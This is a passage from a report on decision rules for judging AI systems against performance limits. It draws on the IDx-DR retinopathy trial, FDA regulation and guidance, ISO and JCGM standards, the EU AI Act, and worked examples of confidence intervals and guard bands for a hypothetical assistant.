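With this many cases, requiring the whole interval to be above 75% is more lenient than requiring the estimate to be above 85%, so using an interval does not by itself make a test strict. A reader who knows only that a device "met its limit" cannot tell how strict the test was.

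Whether 75% is good enough is a medical judgement. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining eyes directly had sensitivities of 33% to 73% by the same grading standard. The severity of the missed cases also matters. IDx-DR detected 37 of the 38 people whose disease threatened their sight, so nearly all of the 25 people it missed had a milder form.

### Missing results and the grading standard

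The main figures leave out another 73 people who completed the trial. Forty of them had no complete expert grading. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated a worst case in which IDx-DR was wrong about all 40. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with a reported interval from 76.7% to 84.2%, still above the limit of 75%.

That interval looks too narrow. A sensitivity of 80.7% implies about 214 people with the disease. With that many people, the Wilson interval starts at 75.0% and the exact interval at 74.9%, so in the worst case, whether the device passes would depend on which interval is used. The worst case is an extreme assumption, since IDx-DR was right about most of the people the experts did grade.

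The other 33 people had a grading, but IDx-DR rejected their photographs as too poor to analyse. Ten of them had more than mild retinopathy. Counting those ten as missed would reduce the observed sensitivity from 87.4% to 83.2%. But under the device's label, clinics should retest or refer anyone without a result, so one could instead count the ten as detected, which would raise sensitivity to 88.0%. The other 23 would then count as unnecessary referrals, and specificity would fall from 89.5% to 86.3%. A decision rule should specify in advance how to count tests that give no result.

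The interval is also valid only if the expert gradings are correct. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch study in which IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 91% under one grading standard and 68% under another. This 23-point difference is more than twice the width of the interval in the American trial. With a limit of 75%, the estimate would pass under the first standard and fail under the second.

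### What US regulators ask for

The US regulation for retinal diagnostic software, in eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*, requires a confidence interval for every performance measure, both in the maker's evidence and on the label. Makers must justify any assumption that several samples from one patient are independent. They must also study how much results vary with the user and the camera. But the regulation sets no minimum sensitivity or confidence level, and it does not specify whether the estimate or the end of the interval must meet a limit.

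Limits can differ between devices that do the same job. Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* lists a sensitivity limit of 82% and a specificity limit of 87% for a competing system that the FDA cleared in November 2022. As Innolitics describes them, these limits seem to have applied to the lower confidence bound, which would make them considerably stricter than the limits of 75% and 77.5% for IDx-DR.

The regulation also requires predictive values, which depend on how common the disease is. In the IDx-DR trial, 73% of people with a positive result had more than mild retinopathy. With the same sensitivity and specificity, that share would fall to about half in a clinic where only 10% of patients had it. A limit on predictive value therefore has to specify the population.

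In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance for AI devices in general. It recommends setting performance criteria in advance, giving confidence intervals for all performance estimates, and describing any differences between the tested and released versions. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising this guidance is a top priority for the 2027 fiscal year, so it was still a draft in October 2026. Guidance for devices based on generative AI is at an earlier stage. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for views on how to evaluate these devices before sale.

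### Later evidence on IDx-DR

A trial's verdict applies to the conditions of the trial, and clinics may use the device differently. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) tested IDx-DR on 875 inpatients at a German diabetes hospital. They did not dilate pupils or retake photographs that IDx-DR had rejected. IDx-DR graded only 63.4% of the patients. Staff could not get photographs of another 10.5%, and IDx-DR could not analyse the photographs of the remaining 26.1%.

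In the American trial, IDx-DR gave a result for 96.1% of the people the experts had graded. But staff there could retake the photographs and use eye drops, and only 64.7% of participants completed the photographs at the first attempt. That is close to the German figure, so the difference in procedure may explain much of the gap. The patients also differed, because the German study included children and people with known eye disease. Its staff also photographed some patients with a camera that the FDA's authorisation does not cover.

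When IDx-DR gave a grade, it rated the disease as more severe than the ophthalmologists did in 41.0% of cases and less severe in 4.8%. These errors are mostly on the safe side for patients, but they could send many people to a specialist unnecessarily.

The results also depended on the person taking the photographs. For a medical student in the German study, the share of patients whose photographs IDx-DR could not analyse fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth. After a break of more than six months, it was 18.8%. The FDA's summary describes a more reassuring study, in which three operators using two cameras tested 24 people ten times each. Excluding five unusable sets of photographs, 23 of the 24 people got the same result every time. The operators were trained and followed the full procedure, so the study could not show the effect of skipping parts of it.

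For version 2.3 of the software, which the FDA cleared in 2022, the maker reused data from the original trial. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* gives a sensitivity of 87.69%, with an interval from 82.24% to 91.95%. Testing two versions on the same patients makes it easier to see whether the software has become worse, but it does not show how the new version performs on today's patients. Developers who reuse one set of images many times may also start to fit their software to it.

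### Decision rules and guard bands

Measurement scientists have general rules for comparing an uncertain result with a limit. The JCGM, the committee responsible for the guide to measurement uncertainty, set out several in a companion guide, JCGM 106, which OIML republished as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012).

- Simple acceptance passes a system if the measured value meets the limit.
- Guarded acceptance passes it only if the measured value beats the limit by a margin, called a guard band. This makes false passes rare.
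- Guarded rejection fails it only if the measured value misses the limit by more than the guard band. This makes false fails rare.

JCGM 106 assumes that the assessor has already corrected all known significant systematic errors. A guard band based on the standard error therefore does not protect against problems such as leaked test questions.

ISO's *Statistical methods* (2022), a related standard numbered ISO 10576, compares the whole uncertainty interval with the limit. The system passes if the interval lies entirely on the permitted side and fails if it lies entirely on the other side. If the interval contains the limit, the result is inconclusive. Eurachem's *Use of uncertainty information in compliance assessment* (2021), a guide for chemistry laboratories, also allows inconclusive results.

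ISO recommends setting the limit without an allowance for uncertainty. A regulator that wants an accuracy of 85% should set the limit at 85% and account for uncertainty in the decision rule. If the regulator raised the limit to 88% to be safe without saying so, the assessor might add a guard band as well, creating a second safety margin.

### 180 right answers against a limit of 85%

Suppose the customer-service assistant from the start of this report, which got 180 of 200 questions right, must have an accuracy of at least 85%. Simple acceptance passes it, since its score is 90%. If the whole 95% interval has to be above 85%, the verdict depends on how the assessor calculates the interval.

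| Method | Lower end of the 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Usual bell-curve method | 85.8% | Pass |
| Wilson | 85.1% | Pass |
| Exact | 84.98% | Inconclusive |

The exact method is the strictest here because it guarantees that a system at the limit passes no more than 2.5% of the time. A system with a true accuracy of 85% would get 180 or more questions right 2.55% of the time, so a score of 180 narrowly fails. The evidence is practically the same under all three methods, but the decision rule should name one because an assessor who chose the method after seeing the score could determine whether the system passes.

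A Bayesian assessor could instead calculate the probability that the assistant meets the requirement. With a flat prior, this probability is 97.6%, just enough to pass a rule that requires 97.5%. With the prior from the earlier example, equivalent to 80 right answers on 100 other questions, it is about 80%. A rule of this kind must therefore also specify the prior.

For a limit L and n questions, a guard band of 1.96 standard errors gives an approximate pass mark of

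L + 1.96√(L(1 − L)/n) = 85% + 4.9% = 89.9%.

With the exact method, the assistant needs 181 right answers, or 90.5%. The table compares the three rules for a system 3 points below the limit and one 3 points above it.

| Decision rule | Right answers needed out of 200 | Chance that a system with 82% accuracy passes | Chance that a system with 88% accuracy fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | 170 | 16% | 8% |
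| Guarded acceptance | 181 | Under 0.1% | 84% |
| Guarded rejection | 160 | 80% | Under 0.1% |

Guarded acceptance almost eliminates false passes for the 82% system, but it also rejects the 88% system 84% of the time. ISO accepts this trade-off, explaining that keeping false passes rare means tolerating a large risk of not passing systems that barely meet the requirement.

The choice should depend on which mistake does more harm. Guarded acceptance suits a medical device that could miss a serious disease, while guarded rejection suits a regulator who wants to withdraw a product only on strong evidence. Anthropic's 2025 "cannot rule out" rule is a form of guarded acceptance, because Anthropic could release a model without the stronger safeguards only if the evidence ruled out the danger.

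### Testing again after an inconclusive result

An "inconclusive" category makes guarded acceptance less harsh. The assistant would pass with at least 181 right answers and fail with at most 159, and any score in between would be inconclusive. The 88% system would hardly ever fail, but its result would be inconclusive about 84% of the time. The assessor would need about 1,100 questions to give it an 80% chance of passing.

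ISO recommends testing in two stages. If the assessor asks another 200 questions after an inconclusive result and applies the same rule to all 400, the 88% system's chance of passing rises from 16% to 39%. The second stage also slightly increases false passes. A system just below the limit would pass 2.9% of the time, compared with 1.5% in a single stage. ISO provides a one-stage procedure for cases where that increase is unacceptable.

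Adding questions until the system passed would increase the risk further, so the rule should fix the number of stages. It should also specify what happens if the final result is still inconclusive, which ISO leaves open. A company might keep the assistant out of service or let it draft replies for a person to check.

### Standards and laws without an interval

A draft international standard on statistical tests of neural networks, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), uses simple acceptance. One of its procedures counts a system as robust if its measured failure rate is below a threshold set in advance. Another compares an estimated probability of failure with a critical value in the same way. Neither procedure requires a confidence interval. Voting on the draft had closed by June 2026, but ISO/IEC had not published a final text.

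If the pass rule requires neither a confidence interval nor a minimum sample size, a poor system can pass a small test. If the maximum failure rate is 15%, a system that fails two of 20 cases passes, although the exact 95% interval for its failure rate runs from 1% to 32%. A system with a true failure rate of 20% would pass such a test about a fifth of the time. With 2,000 cases, it would almost never pass.

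The draft also requires the assessor to check each part of a system's domain of use against its own threshold, which can cause a system to fail even if its true failure rate is acceptable in every part. Suppose the threshold is 15% in each of ten kinds of weather, and the system's true failure rate is 12% in all of them. With 200 tests in each, its measured failure rate would miss the threshold in at least one kind of weather 71% of the time.

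The draft requires developers to set and justify thresholds before the assessment, which prevents them from choosing a threshold to fit the result. It could account for small samples by requiring the upper end of a stated interval to be below the threshold. It would also need a rule for combining the pass-or-fail results of the separate weather tests.

The European Union's AI Act is less specific. It requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and their providers to test them against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand. The Act sets no confidence level or method for comparing an uncertain result with a threshold. One provider could therefore treat 180 right answers out of 200 as meeting an 85% threshold, while a more cautious one could call the same result inconclusive.

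### Expiry dates and capability indices

Many AI systems will sometimes break a requirement, so it makes sense to state how often a system meets it and how long that estimate is valid. For example, an assessor might conclude that an assistant answers at least 85% of questions correctly and that this conclusion is valid for six months.

The expiry date needs a justification. If the lower end of the interval is 87% and accuracy could plausibly fall by half a point a month as customers' questions change, the lower end could reach an 85% limit in four months. The rate of decline is often a guess. A new model or prompt can also change accuracy overnight, so the verdict should lapse after any such change as well as on a fixed date. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers plans that medical device makers submit in advance for changing their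 AI software.

A capability index summarises in one number how well a result can support a verdict. JCGM 106 includes one for requirements with both an upper and a lower limit, which divides the width of the permitted range by four times the standard uncertainty. AI tests usually have only one limit, so a more useful index would be

(measured value − limit) / standard error.

For the assistant, this is (90 − 85)/2.12, or about 2.4. The index makes it easy to compare the strength of evidence from different tests. But a system that scored 86% on about 6,700 questions would get the same index, even though it is only 1 point above the limit. More questions raise the index without making the system better. An assessor should report the index only alongside the score and the interval.

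### A model statement of a verdict

Developers often publish much less information than these rules require, and many test scores still lack error bars. For a pass or fail result, the reader needs to know the limit and the decision rule as well as the error bar. The table shows a possible format, filled in for the imaginary assistant and for the sensitivity result in the IDx-DR trial.

| Part of the statement | Customer-service assistant | IDx-DR |
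|---|---|---|
| System version | Version 2.4, with its prompt and tools as of 1 December 2026 | Version 2.0.0 US |
| Target quantity | Share of customers' questions answered correctly | Share of people with more than mild retinopathy whom it detects |
| Limit | At least 85% | Above 75% |
| Decision rule | Pass if the whole 95% interval meets the limit, fail if none of it does, otherwise ask 200 more questions | Pass if the lower end of the 95% interval is above the limit |
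| Result | 180 of 200, or 90% | 173 of 198, or 87.4% |
| Interval and method | 84.98% to 93.8%, exact | 81.8% to 91.2%, logistic regression |
| Verdict | Inconclusive | Pass |
| Errors not included | Wrong answer key, leaked questions, differences from customers' real questions | Missing gradings, unusable photographs, mistakes by the expert readers |
| Conditions | Questions in English about orders, one run per question | Adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, Topcon NW400 camera, retakes and eye drops when needed |
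| Expiry | 1 June 2027, or any change to the model, prompt or tools | No date, but significant software changes need a new submission to the FDA |

IDx-DR would need a second statement for specificity, since the trial required both results to pass. The assessor should publish the version, target quantity, limit, decision rule and method before the test begins. For the assistant, choosing the Wilson method after the test would alone change the result from "inconclusive" to a pass.
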